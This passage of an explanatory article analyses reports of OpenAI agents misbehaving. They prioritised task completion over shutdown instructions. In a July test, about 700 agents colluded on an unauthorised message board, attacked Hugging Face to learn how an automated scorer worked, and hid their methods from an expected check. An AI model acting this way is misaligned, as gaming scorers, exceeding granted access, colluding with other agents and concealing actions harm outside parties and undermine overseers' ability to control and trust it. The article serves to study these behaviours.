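In the contest case, as in the shutdown tests, the model faced two conflicting instructions and followed the one that completed the task as written. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer, so some apparent determination may be the result of forgetting instructions. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and later restored limited use.

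OpenAI compared different models rather than stages of one model's training, so its comparison does not isolate the effect of reward. The later models' greater persistence coincides with training for long tasks, but also with greater ability, and an earlier model may have given up only because it could not find a way to continue.

The other disclosure concerned a security test of OpenAI's agents in July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

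Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. The researchers thought stealing correct answers was a lesser motive, since many agents were already confident that no legitimate solution existed. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined it quickly. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

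This looks like reward-seeking, since the agents tried to get a score without doing the work it was supposed to measure. But although they worked out early how to produce the expected answers, they spent most of their effort hiding how they got them, because they expected the scorer to check. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so an agent that simply submitted the answer would have passed. A policy that maximized the score would have done that, and these agents were far from that policy because they were wrong about the scorer.

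Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, or that ended their own run, to gather information for the others. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that protects its own operation or score. The group's project persisted in these cases. It is unknown whether training had rewarded this kind of cooperation or whether the agents drew on the many human examples in their pretraining text.

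Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had suggested the DeepMind shutdown study, argued in June 2026 that developers run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week at most. He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-term goals that power-seeking requires. The July incident mostly fits this expectation because the goal was a score on the current test, but the methods were far more ambitious than "grabbing" suggests.

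Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. They could not run the main model involved, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents tried to disguise their actions but not their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI avoids training on that reasoning, though the agents may also have picked up the idea from what they had read about the test.

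OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. Reward could therefore have reinforced the behaviour, but its presence during training does not show that this happened. Finding out would require comparing how often agents used the boards before and after particular updates, and checking whether the runs that used them scored higher. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs, and it estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
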